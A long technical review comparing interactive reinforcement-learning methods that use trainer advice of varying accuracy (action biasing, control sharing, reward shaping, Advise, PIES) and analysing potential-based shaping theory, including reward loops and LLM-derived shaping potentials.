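With the moderate trainer, the large label values worked well in both games, as 100 points had done, but with the poor trainer a value of zero was best. The difference was clearest in Pac-Man, where labels worth 1,000 points raised the reward above the baseline at C = 0.8 but pushed it far below at C = 0.55. A label value chosen with a good trainer can therefore seriously harm performance with a bad one.

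In this test, Griffith and colleagues tried no label values between 0 and 500 points, which left out the most interesting ones. Under Boltzmann selection, Advise acts like action biasing with each label worth an amount proportional to ln(C/(1 − C)), which is 1.39 at C = 0.8 and 0.20 at C = 0.55. By that measure, a label should count about a seventh as much at the lower accuracy. If 100 points is about right for the moderate trainer, about 14 would be right for the poor one. There was probably little to gain, however, because Advise itself made almost no use of the poor trainer.

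The older methods can also fail because their influence fades too early. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6 by 6 grid with four cars, which has 33,360 states. They couldn't label that many by hand, so they ran Bayesian Q-learning for 50,000 episodes, repeated this 500 times, and treated the highest-valued action in each state as correct. They used the moderate trainer, left all the settings unchanged, and averaged 160 runs of 50,000 episodes.

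Advise still learned faster than the baseline, while action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping made almost no difference. The weights in those three methods had faded before the advice could be useful. If the decay is a subtraction, the weight from one label lasts a thousand steps, but an agent that visited all 33,360 states equally often would return to each one only about every 33,000 steps. Real agents visit some states more often than others, but many labels would still expire before they could be used. Advise keeps its label counts indefinitely, so a label has the same effect on the feedback policy whenever the agent returns.

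Griffith and colleagues say the other methods could recover their former performance with a hand-tuned higher weight and slower decay. But a slower decay would also make wrong advice last longer. In the small Pac-Man game, the weights already decayed too slowly for a trainer at C = 0.55.

### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison arguably favored Advise, which was given the true value of C, the trainer's accuracy, in every test. The older methods used settings tuned for a trainer that never erred, even when C was 0.55.

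Griffith and colleagues reply that knowing C would not have determined the label value and weights for the other methods. They also concede that other settings might have done better with poor feedback, so they ran the label-size test.

That test makes the objection stronger at C = 0.55. If the advice is given no weight, action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping are all the same as the baseline, so each would have scored 0 in both games, while Advise scored −0.01 and 0.02. Someone who knew that the trainer was barely better than chance could have switched the advice off and done about as well as Advise. The large losses in the table therefore measure what happens when a designer trusts a poor trainer as if it were perfect. They do not show that the older methods must do harm at that accuracy.

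The objection is weaker elsewhere. With the perfect trainer, the older methods used the settings that suited them best, and Advise still led by 0.77 to 0.58 in Pac-Man and by 0.45 to 0.16 in Frogger. It also led when correct feedback was rare, although the older methods' settings suited frequent feedback. In Pac-Man with the moderate trainer, however, Advise was given the true accuracy and still lost to two methods that were not given it.

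In practice, a designer seldom knows C, the feedback's true accuracy, exactly, so Advise would have to work with a guess, like the older methods. A fair comparison at C = 0.55 would give Advise an assumed accuracy close to 1, to match the confidence built into the other methods' settings. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong guesses only with a trainer whose true accuracy was 0.8.

None of the paper's three conference reviewers raised the tuning problem, but Griffith and colleagues had to answer several other doubts. Two reviewers thought the games were too easy or called them toy problems. The team replied that the games tested robustness to different settings and kinds of feedback, and that the results justified work on harder tasks. One of the two also wanted to see feedback on fewer than 1% of actions, compared with 10% in the sparsest test.

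The same reviewer worried about systematically inconsistent feedback. An animal trainer who wants a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The early approvals are wrong if taken as labels of the optimal action. Griffith and colleagues answered that such feedback would still guide exploration, and that the agent would follow its own learned policy once the feedback stopped, but they had not tested this. In Advise, the early approvals would also remain in the label count until later labels or the agent's own experience outweighed them.

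Another reviewer objected that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even if one is unreliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that feedback with C near 0.5 hardly changes the combined policy, and the scores of −0.01 and 0.02 are consistent with this. The reviewer's complaint about the amount of feedback required is harder to dismiss, because the simulated trainer already knew the best action in every state and the agent could have started from demonstrations of that policy instead of waiting for thousands of labels. Griffith and colleagues replied that criticising an action is sometimes easier than demonstrating a whole task, and that Advise can also turn a demonstration into labels.

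### A second comparison with different advice

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation, but not Advise. They tested the methods on the same small Pac-Man game and on Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps, and loses a point when the pole falls.

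Their learner used ordinary Q-learning and trained for 30,000 episodes in Pac-Man and 2,000 in Cart-Pole. The influence weight started at 1 and fell in equal steps to zero by the last episode, whatever the trainer did. They reported learning curves averaged over 20 runs. Labels were worth 10 points in most tests, a tenth of the value Griffith and colleagues used for action biasing.

The trainer also gave a different kind of advice, called action advice, in which it named one action and the program assigned +10 to that action and −10 to all the others. Pac-Man has four moves, so random advice would have an accuracy of 0.25. If the trainer's mistakes fall evenly on the other three moves, a suggestion at C = 0.55 favours the named move over any single alternative by 3.7 to 1, whereas a right/wrong label at that accuracy shifts the odds by only 1.2 to 1.

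With advice at every step and a nominal accuracy of C = 0.55, action biasing and control sharing did better than plain Q-learning in Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man, while reward shaping and Q augmentation matched it. In Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing did much worse than plain Q-learning at the same nominal accuracy. The two results are consistent because the advice that Yu and colleagues simulated was much more informative.

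Cart-Pole has only two actions, so C = 0.5 is chance level. With advice at every step and C = 0.5, all four methods did much worse than Q-learning, and control sharing did not converge. When Yu and colleagues raised C to 0.51, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning. At C = 0.8, with advice on only 1% of steps, all four methods learned faster than Q-learning.

Raising C from 0.50 to 0.51 means one fewer mistake per hundred suggestions, and with 20 runs, the change in results may be partly due to chance. Reward shaping could also plausibly produce this change because it averages many pieces of advice into the Q-values. At C = 0.51, the correct action receives an average bonus of 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2 points, and the wrong one receives −0.2. The difference of 0.4 is noticeable next to a task reward of one point per step, and it disappears at C = 0.5, leaving only noise. Control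 sharing cannot average advice this way, and at a weight of 1 it carries out every suggestion. Action biasing nearly does the same, because each suggestion shifts the comparison between the two actions by 20 points.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the usual preference for methods that act directly on the choice of action is justified only when the trainer makes few mistakes. When mistakes were frequent, action biasing and control sharing did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation. But the advantage of reward shaping and Q augmentation depended on small labels. When they raised the label value from 10 to 100 points, both methods did much worse, even though the trainer made few errors.

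Griffith and colleagues' scores support this conclusion only for control sharing, which was the worst method in both games at C = 0.55. At that level, action biasing did slightly better than reward shaping, scoring −0.33 against −0.47 in Pac-Man, with labels worth 100 points for both methods. Which of these two methods tolerates errors better therefore seems to depend on the label value and the task.

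In their survey, Najar and Chetouani judge that policy-shaping methods perform better overall, citing Knox and Stone as well as Griffith and colleagues. They use the term "policy shaping" broadly, so it covers both control sharing and Advise. These two methods ranked at opposite ends when feedback accuracy was low, so the survey's overall judgment is a poor guide for anyone who expects an unreliable trainer.

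### Letting the learner choose the method

Since no method was best everywhere, Yu and colleagues built a learner that chooses among the four. It keeps a score w for each method, starting at zero, and picks one at the start of every episode, with a higher probability for methods with higher scores. After the episode, it compares the total task reward R with the scores and updates each of them:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + τ · (simᵢ / Σ simⱼ) · (R − wᵢ)

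Here τ is a learning rate and simᵢ measures how closely method i would have behaved like the one that was running. To compute simᵢ, the program multiplies the probabilities that method i would have taken the same action at each step of the episode. One episode can therefore provide evidence about several methods. In Pac-Man, with four moves and 10% random exploration, a method that prefers the action taken chooses it with probability 0.925, and a method that prefers a different action chooses it with probability 0.025. A single disagreement divides the similarity by 37, so most of each update goes to methods that would have played almost the same game.

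The adaptive learner did slightly better than action biasing and control sharing in Pac-Man at C = 0.55. It converged faster than all four methods when the trainer was right 80% of the time and gave advice on 10% of steps. With advice on 1% of steps, the differences were very small.

The scores depend on the task's reward, so the learner can detect a failing method without knowing C. But if all four methods are below the baseline, as they were in Cart-Pole at C = 0.5, choosing the best of them still leaves the learner with a harmful one. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues added plain Q-learning as a fifth option and made the other four give wrong guidance from the 200th episode. The learner detected the change and adapted. The no-advice option lets the learner ignore a bad trainer, although it still has to spend some episodes on the failing methods before it can detect that they are failing.

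Ten volunteers also trained the agents, five times each, in sessions of about 1 to 1.5 hours. They advised on about 1% of the steps, mostly early in training, which worked better than spreading the advice out or giving it late. In Pac-Man, the adaptive learner did best. It chose action biasing most often until learning converged, and Yu and colleagues think its occasional use of the other methods reduced the effect of the volunteers' mistakes. Action biasing and control sharing again beat reward shaping and Q augmentation in that game. In Cart-Pole, the individual methods were only slightly better than Q-learning.

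The volunteers trained the Pac-Man agent better than the simulated trainer did with the same early schedule. The simulated trainer had only one winning policy and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves towards the ghost that would have reached the food sooner. The volunteers accepted several good strategies. A simulated trainer that follows its own policy consistently can therefore still give wrong advice when a task has more than one solution. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this problem by lowering the reward for additional optimal actions. *Interactive RL via Online Human Demonstrations* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) later replaced right/wrong judgements with demonstrations during learning, partly to reduce the uncertainty that human criticism introduces.

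### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of the four methods. The closest recent work tests a single method at different levels of feedback accuracy or compares ways of storing advice.

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, tested a learner that follows advice whenever it arrives and otherwise uses Q-learning, which is control sharing with a weight that never fades. The agent had to reach a goal that moved every ten episodes among five positions on a grid, and its advice came from a program that had already learned to reach the goal's current position. Mistaken advice was always the worst action in the adviser's Q-table. They combined five levels of accuracy, from 0.2 to 1.0, with five levels of availability, and ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 episodes.

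Q-learning alone averaged −15.83 points per episode. Advice brought clear gains only when accuracy and availability were both at least 0.6. At 0.6 for both, the average was 0.45, and with perfect advice at every step it was 9.23. Below these thresholds, the results were about the same as without advice. (The success rate of 85% that Mesto and Cruz give for perfect advice is too low for an average of 9.23, as reaching the goal pays only 10 points.)

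An obedient learner gained a lot from a trainer who recommended the worst move 40% of the time, while the cleaning robots of Cruz and colleagues gained nothing significant at 75% accuracy. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Q-learning alone reached the moving goal in only 18% of episodes, so bad advice could not make performance much worse. The adviser also knew where the goal had moved, whereas the learner alone had to search for it. Break-even accuracy is low when the learner would otherwise fail, and this design could hardly have revealed a method that does serious harm.

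Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, compared several methods that store advice and reuse it in similar situations. The learners follow stored advice with a probability that starts at 80% and then falls, so these methods are also related to control sharing. The paper's new method uses a neural network to recognise similar situations, retrieves up to five earlier suggestions, and rejects them if they differ too much. It improved early learning when the adviser was perfect. When the adviser's accuracy was lowered to 90% on a simulated four-legged robot, the new method was as sensitive to noisy advice as the others.

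Reusing advice spreads mistakes as well as good suggestions. On the four-legged robot, the older version of the method, which groups situations into a few clusters, reused suggestions about 142,000 times, compared with about 120,000 to 127,000 times for the new version. Checking whether stored suggestions agree can remove isolated errors, but it does not test whether the advice is good. The check also does not apply to new advice, which the learner follows immediately. When the robot receives advice on half of the steps and the advice is 90% accurate, it follows a new wrong suggestion on about 5% of all steps.

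## Why can wrong advice in the reward spoil the final policy?

A reinforcement learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward. If a designer adds a trainer's labels to the task's reward, wrong labels can change which policy that is. The learner may then settle on behaviour that never completes the task, and further training only makes that behaviour more reliable. Of the four methods, only reward shaping carries this risk directly, because action biasing, control sharing and policy shaping don't change the reward.

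### A loop that pays more than the goal

Suppose a game pays 500 points for reaching the goal and charges one point per step, like the version of Frogger that Griffith and colleagues used. Each label is worth 100 points, the influence weight is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent steps forward from square A to square B, and the trainer rightly approves. The agent then steps back to A, and the trainer wrongly approves again. Both steps earn 100 − 1 = 99 points, so going back and forth forever is worth

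99 + 0.99 × 99 + 0.99² × 99 + … = 99/(1 − 0.99) = 9,900

Reaching the goal earns 500 points and ends the game. Ten approved steps along the way add less than 1,000 points, which is still not enough to make reaching the goal worth more than moving back and forth between A and B. An agent that does the latter has therefore learned correctly from the rewards it received. If the trainer had disapproved of the backward step, each cycle would have gained 99 points and lost 101, for a net loss of 2.

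The loop also earns more than the goal if the trainer says nothing about the backward step. Each cycle then gains 99 points and loses one, so repeating the loop is worth about 4,900 points in total. This fits a footnote in which Griffith and colleagues warn that reward shaping can trap an agent in a loop if the trainer comments too rarely or makes mistakes. The arithmetic also explains why they had to keep each label's value at one point in Frogger. With a weight of 1, a one-point approval only cancels the penalty for the step, so the loop earns nothing. A ten-point approval leaves nine points per step, which makes the loop worth 900, again more than the goal.

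In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between adjacent cells until the ghost drove it away. The footnote calls the reward-shaping results "misleading" because the ghost limited the damage in Pac-Man and the tiny labels limited it in Frogger. The published scores therefore probably understate how much reward shaping can harm a learner that nothing interrupts.

Random errors are less dangerous here than consistent ones. If a trainer flips 20% of labels independently, the forward step earns an average bonus of 60 points and the backward step an average penalty of 60, so the loop still loses an average of 2 points per cycle. A run of wrong labels can sustain the loop only temporarily. But a trainer who always misjudges the same backward step creates a permanent loop, even if every other label is correct.

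### Loops without any wrong advice

The best-known example of an agent looping to collect reward comes from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the problem on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice gave it one point for every move right or down.

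All of this advice was correct, since every such move leads towards the goal. Yet the learner that received these points as reward got worse over its 100 episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one point for the goal, the direct route of 38 moves is worth about 32 points, while alternating between right and left forever is worth about 50. Accurate advice therefore does little to make reward shaping safe, because a learner gains from a loop whenever going somewhere earns more points than coming back loses.

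The same kind of bonus did less harm when Harutyunyan and colleagues tried it on a pole-balancing task. A cycle that keeps the episode going is good in that task, but it delays success in a task with a goal.

Human trainers often make loops rewarding because they praise more than they criticise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents that learned from human feedback with no task reward. In a grid maze whose shortest route took 19 moves, 86.6% of trainers created "positive circuits", cycles whose feedback adds up to more than zero. Agents performed best at low discount factors, and their performance fell sharply as the factor approached 1.

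A lower discount factor makes endless approval worth less. At 0.8, the loop between A and B is worth 495 points instead of 9,900, which is less than the goal is worth from the square next to it. But a 500-point goal 19 moves away is then worth only about 9 points at the start, so the agent has little reason to look for it. Knox and Stone found that another remedy was to return the agent to the start after it reached the goal, without ending the learning episode, so that success no longer cut off approval. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1, provided the agent could calculate nearly the best policy for the feedback it had received.

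Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, found the same cycling problem in a neural-network learner for the video games Bowling and Skiing. Their program added points when the agent took the action rated best by a model of the trainer's feedback, or reached a state the model rated good. It subtracted nothing for bad actions or states, so the agent lost little by going back. They added a penalty for moments when the screen hardly changed, which worked well in both games. But such a penalty detects only an agent that is nearly standing still, so it would miss one that loops through many different screens. Xiao and colleagues suggest turning the feedback into a potential-based reward instead.

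### Bonuses that cancel

Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal in some task, so a designer who knows nothing about the task has no other safe choice.

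The proof rests on a cancellation. The total bonus over a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The potential of every later state except the last cancels in the same way, leaving a total of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

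In the loop between A and B, suppose the potential is Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 100, and the discount factor is 0.99. The forward step from A to B earns a bonus of 0.99 × 100 − 0 = 99, and the backward step earns 0.99 × 0 − 100 = −100. The backward step comes one step later, so its bonus is discounted to −99 and the two cancel, leaving only the penalty for moving. If the designer wrongly rates A above B, the backward step earns a positive bonus and the forward step a negative one, but the bonuses still add up to the same total for the loop as for the route to the goal.

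Bahrpeyma points out that every step of a cycle can earn a positive bonus, contrary to a common description of the theorem in which a cycle earns no bonus at all. Suppose every square except the goal has a potential of −10,000. Each step in either direction then earns 0.99 × (−10,000) + 10,000 = 100 points, exactly like the trainer's mistaken approvals, and looping forever earns a discounted total of 10,000. But the goal has a potential of zero, so the step onto it also earns 10,000, all at once. With ordinary labels, the learner has a reason to delay finishing the game, because finishing means giving up all future approval. The potential-based bonus removes that reason by giving the learner the same amount at the finish.

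This example works only because the goal's potential is zero. In a game that ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero, so the designer must set the potential of every final state to zero. If a collision in Frogger had a potential of 1,200 and all other states had zero, being hit by a car would be worth −500 + 0.99 × 1,200 = 688 points, more than crossing the road. Bahrpeyma notes that a potential learned during training does not meet this condition automatically, so the program must enforce it.

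### Why the guarantee does not cover learning speed

The theorem is about the total reward policies earn in the long run, not how soon a learner finds the best one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with its Q-values set to the potentials. If both learners store their Q-values in a table and use ε-greedy selection, they behave identically.

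A wrong potential is therefore equivalent to a wrong first guess, which experience eventually corrects, though this may take a long time. If the potential overrates a dead end by 1,000 points, the learner initially favours it. With a learning rate of 0.1, it must try an action there 22 times before the error in that action's Q-value falls below 100, even if the values of the next states are already correct. If the neighbouring states are overrated too, the updates use their inflated values and the correction takes much longer. Potential-based shaping thus removes the risk of a worse final policy, but its break-even accuracy for cumulative reward can still be high.

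The equivalence is also less exact with neural networks. Adding the same constant to every potential should not change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such a shift measurably changed how well shaping worked.

### Turning a trainer's labels into a potential

Trainers usually judge actions, but a standard potential depends only on the state. In 2003, Wiewiora and two colleagues extended the theory to potentials Φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), which lowers each Q-value by Φ(s, a). This shift differs between actions, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing their Q-values.

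Even in this form, the potential can fail to convey the trainer's advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets both potentials to 1. Without discounting, if the first state leads to the second, the bonus for the action in the first is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action gets no encouragement there.

Their solution, dynamic potential-based advice, lets the trainer hand out points freely and learns the potential from them. If A(s, a) is the number of points for an action, a second table is updated alongside the Q-values:

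Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is a learning rate. Once the table settles, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a), the points that the trainer intended. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the learner would not need to add anything back if the table started at zero. In their tests on the 20 by 20 grid and pole balancing, where the advice was good, a learner using the method learned faster than one without advice.

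Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the argument. The Q-values are shifted by the current potential, Φₜ, not the initial one, Φ₀, so starting the table at zero protects only the agent's first choice. The original claim is also doubtful because, if the bonus comes to equal the trainer's points, the learner ends up with the same rewards as under ordinary reward shaping and can gain reward by repeating the same loops. The method probably succeeded on the 20 by 20 grid only because the table had not settled within 100 episodes.

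Potentials that rate only states can change during training without this problem, because the shift is then the same for every action in a state. Bahrpeyma adds that each bonus must use the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. If a program stores old experience and later updates only one of these two values, the potentials no longer cancel.

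Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw on a 2 by 2 grid where reaching the goal earned one point. A "bad expert" gave one point for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to converge to the shortest route, even when they raised the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. The corrected version, which adds Φₜ back, found it.

The correction also removed the benefit of good advice. When an expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than one without advice. The potential becomes more negative each time the trainer approves an action, but the Q-value, which contains the matching bonus, lags behind. Suppose an approved action earns one point of advice, gives no task reward and ends the episode. With the learning rates used for good advice, 0.2 for the Q-values and 0.1 for the potential, the action's score, Q +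 Φ, is −0.10 after the first visit, −0.17 after the second and −0.22 after the third. Untried actions still score 0, so for a while the trainer's approval makes an action look worse than an untried one. Once both tables settle, the bonus and the correction cancel and the advice has no effect.

### Taking the advice out of the reward

The alternative that Behboudian and colleagues propose, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the second table but leaves the reward alone. The learner takes the action with the largest value of

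Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

and updates its Q-values from the task's reward only. The minus sign is there because Φ adds up the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches zero. PIES is thus a form of action biasing, except that its table estimates the long-run value of following the advice instead of storing the label for a single action.

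On the 2 by 2 grid, PIES found the shortest route despite the bad expert. With the good expert, it learned only slightly faster than the learner without advice because the task was so easy. Good advice through PIES clearly improved learning on the 20 by 20 grid and on pole balancing.

The evidence on bad advice is limited, since only the 2 by 2 grid tested it. Behboudian and colleagues also set the fade separately for each expert, so that the advice's weight reached zero after about 5 episodes with the bad expert and about 50 with the good one. A designer who knows that an expert is bad could ignore the advice, so the experiment does not show how much PIES loses when nobody knows the expert's quality. Even with a slow fade, bad advice should not spoil PIES's final policy, because the Q-values never contain the advice. Bahrpeyma accordingly credits PIES with recovering the optimal policy once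 the advice's influence has vanished, and puts dynamic potential-based advice in the weakest of five classes of guarantee.

### Scores from language models

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to a language model acting as the trainer. The model divides a task into subgoals, such as "pick up the key", and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this rating multiplied by a constant c. The paper concludes that the ratings can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies, and contrasts this with methods in which a language model writes the reward function itself.

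Hounwanou and colleagues did not measure how well an agent learns when the ratings are wrong. Their numerical test compared all four possible policies on a problem with three states and two actions, without training an agent. The same policy was best under each of four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward. In their only training experiment, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. They switched off the shaping bonus (c = 0) because rating every step would have taken weeks on their computers, so the experiment does not show how the bonus affects learning. The agent that followed the language model's subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and an ordinary learner in 28.1%, with only three short runs of each.

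The proof also has a gap where the subgoal changes. The bonus is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), where g is the subgoal at the start of the step. If the subgoal then changes to g′, the next bonus subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which does not cancel Φ(s′, g). Just after the agent picks up the key, for example, the rating for "pick up the key" is 1, while the rating for "open the door" may be 0.1. Apart from discounting, the difference of 0.9c stays in the total as a reward for completing the subgoal.

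This matters because completing a subgoal adds reward whether or not the subgoal was useful. In a separate test on 20 tasks, the language model's plans contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in a correct plan written by hand. If c is large, completing useless subgoals can earn more reward than finishing the task quickly, and a program that regularly asks for new plans may offer the same subgoal again. Rating the new state on the new subgoal, with the bonus γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation. The three-state test could not reveal this problem because its potentials depend only on the state.

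That test also wrongly left a nonzero potential on the final state. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value changed from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas it would have been −0.1 if the final state's potential had been zero. The error was harmless because the problem had only one ending and its potential was positive. In a game that can end in success or failure, a high potential on the failure state could change which policy is best.

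### When fading out the bonus is enough

A designer can also add ordinary labels to the reward and reduce their weight to zero. The learner then faces the original task and, with enough exploration and time, can find the optimal policy. The time needed depends on the schedule for reducing the weight and how far the labels have distorted the Q-values.

Looping between A and B earns 100 × (100 × influence weight − 1) points. This is more than the 500 points for reaching the goal until the weight falls to about 0.06. If the weight shrinks by 2% per episode, as in the early TAMER+RL experiments, this takes about 140 episodes. If it falls in equal steps and reaches zero only in the last episode, as in Yu and colleagues' comparison, the loop remains the best policy for 94% of training.

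Under the rule used by Griffith and colleagues, the agent may stay stuck forever, because one comment raises the weight of the trainer's labels far more than a step without comment lowers it. If the agent moves back and forth in front of an attentive trainer, each new comment restores the weight of the labels that keep it there. Fading helps in this case only if the trainer stops commenting or corrects the mistake.

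The Q-values also take time to recover after the bonus ends. Suppose it stops when both moves in the loop have a Q-value of 9,900. Their correct value is now −100, the return from moving back and forth forever. The learner calculates each value from the other, which is just as inflated, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one update removes only about 0.1% of the error. Each value needs about 2,800 updates to fall below 500, so the agent stays in the loop for about 5,600 more steps unless exploration takes it out sooner. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential that overrated both squares by this much would cause a similar delay.

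Fading is therefore enough if the advice's weight becomes negligible in every state well before training ends and the learner keeps exploring and correcting its Q-values afterwards. If exploration stops too early, the agent may never retry a good action that the trainer wrongly punished. A shrinking learning rate can also leave such errors in place. Harutyunyan and colleagues reduced theirs exponentially, and under such a schedule the remaining updates combined may be too small to undo a large error.

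## When does wrong advice about action choice wear off?

Action biasing and control sharing use advice only to choose actions, so they leave the task's reward unchanged and every stored Q-value comes from rewards the agent received. The effect of wrong advice wears off once the advice stops influencing the learner's choices and the learner has tried the better action often enough to learn its value. Either step can take longer than training lasts.

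Wrong advice wears off soonest when the agent uses a suggestion for one action and then discards it. Najar and Chetouani call this decision biasing, because it changes a single decision without altering the policy or building a model of the advice. Other agents keep advice longer, as a fading weight or a stored suggestion, so one mistake can mislead them many times.

### The learner must still try the better action

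Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. But it learns nothing about actions the agent never takes.

Suppose that in one state moving up is worth 60 points and moving down 40, both Q-values start at zero, and the trainer wrongly prefers down. Under control sharing with a weight of 1 or more, the agent moves down on every visit, so the value for down rises to 40 while the value for up stays at zero. After the trainer's influence ends, a learner that always chose the higher-valued action would keep moving down forever. With ε-greedy selection at ε = 0.1, the learner tries up on 5% of visits. At a learning rate of 0.1, it takes eleven tries to raise the value for up above 40, so the learner needs about 220 visits before it prefers the better action.

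Action biasing can recover sooner because it changes only how the learner compares actions and doesn't stop random exploration. The learner may have tried "up" eleven times while the trainer was still misleading it, and it then switches to it as soon as the weight on the advice is low enough.

Recovery also depends on the starting Q-values. If both had started at 100, up would have looked better than down as soon as the trainer lost control, and the learner would have tried it on the next visit. Knox and Stone started their Q-values low, which makes untried actions look bad and leaves recovery to random exploration.

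A learner also has to keep exploring after the advice loses its influence. The learner Mesto and Cruz used reduces ε from 0.2 to 0.01 over about 600 episodes. If wrong advice lost its influence only after ε reached 0.01, the 220 visits in the example would become about 2,200.

SARSA, the algorithm in Knox and Stone's experiments, is on-policy, so its values reflect the trainer's mistakes and it also has to unlearn them. In the example at the end of the section on the four methods, wrong advice lowered the value of the preceding move from 57.8 to 38.2. Once the agent stops following the advice, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error at a learning rate of 0.1, so the error falls below one point after 29 visits.

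### How long the influence lasts

If the decay in the rule that Griffith and colleagues used is a subtraction, the weight from one label falls from 1 to 0.1 after 900 steps without feedback. Each new label adds another 1, so the weight grows as long as the trainer labels the action more than about once per 1,000 steps.

If an action receives a label every 100 steps, for example, its weight is about 90 after 10,000 steps. If the trainer then stops labeling, the weight takes another 90,000 steps to fall to 0.1. If each step instead removes 0.1% of the current weight, the weight levels off at about 10 and falls to 0.1 within 4,600 steps of the last label.

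These times are long compared with the experiments. If a game of the small Pac-Man lasts 20 steps, 300 episodes come to 6,000 steps. With subtraction, advice for an action that collects seven labels early in training would then keep full control of the choice in that state until the end. Control sharing had almost no time to recover in that comparison, so its scores measure the harm done while the trainer's advice controlled the choice of action.

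A fixed schedule can also be too slow. In Yu and colleagues' Cart-Pole test at chance accuracy, the weight reached zero only in the last episode. With 95% of training over, control sharing still let the trainer choose 5% of the actions, and half of those were wrong, which is about five wrong pushes in a 200-step episode.

Knox and Stone's rule for a trainer who can step in at any time caps traces at 1, a safeguard the simplified version lacks. The influence therefore starts to fall from the same maximum however long the trainer has been commenting. That maximum can be large. For action biasing, they multiplied the traces by 100 in one task and 200 in the other, and the predicted feedback usually lay between −2 and 2. A trace of 1 could therefore add 200 or 400 points to an action's score in tasks where each step was worth one point. If the predicted feedback for two actions differs by 2 and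 their Q-values differ by 5 the other way, then with the multiplier of 100 the average trace has to fall to 0.025 before the learner chooses by its own estimate. At that trace, control sharing with their multiplier of 2 would follow the trainer 5% of the time.

### How errors compound

A task takes many steps, and the agent can make a mistake at each one while the advice still has influence. If errors are independent, an agent that follows every suggestion takes ten correct actions in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 when advice accuracy is 0.8, and 0.003 when it is 0.55.

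The harm from wrong advice depends on whether the agent can undo a wrong step. In a long corridor where the trainer says either "forward" or "back" and is right with probability C, an obedient agent advances by an average of 2C − 1 squares per step. It takes about 17 steps to reach a goal ten squares away when C is 0.8, and about 100 when C is 0.55, but it eventually arrives in both cases. If a wrong step leads into a fire or towards a ghost, the episode may end there, so the relevant measure is the probability of making no wrong steps.

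Following the trainer less often limits the damage. With a weight B below 1, the probability that the agent follows no wrong suggestion in ten steps is

(1 − B(1 − C))¹⁰

At an accuracy of 0.8, this rises from 0.11 at full weight to 0.35 at B = 0.5 and 0.82 at B = 0.1. A low weight also makes the agent follow fewer correct suggestions, so it is a good choice only if the trainer is poor or the learner is already competent.

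Cruz and colleagues tested this trade-off with their table-cleaning robots. They varied the probability that the robot carries out a suggestion, which they call learner obedience, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. When the trainer was often wrong, robots that obeyed a quarter of the time did much better than robots that always obeyed. Full obedience was best when the trainer was always right, but even an obedience of 0.25 then earned much more reward than learning alone.

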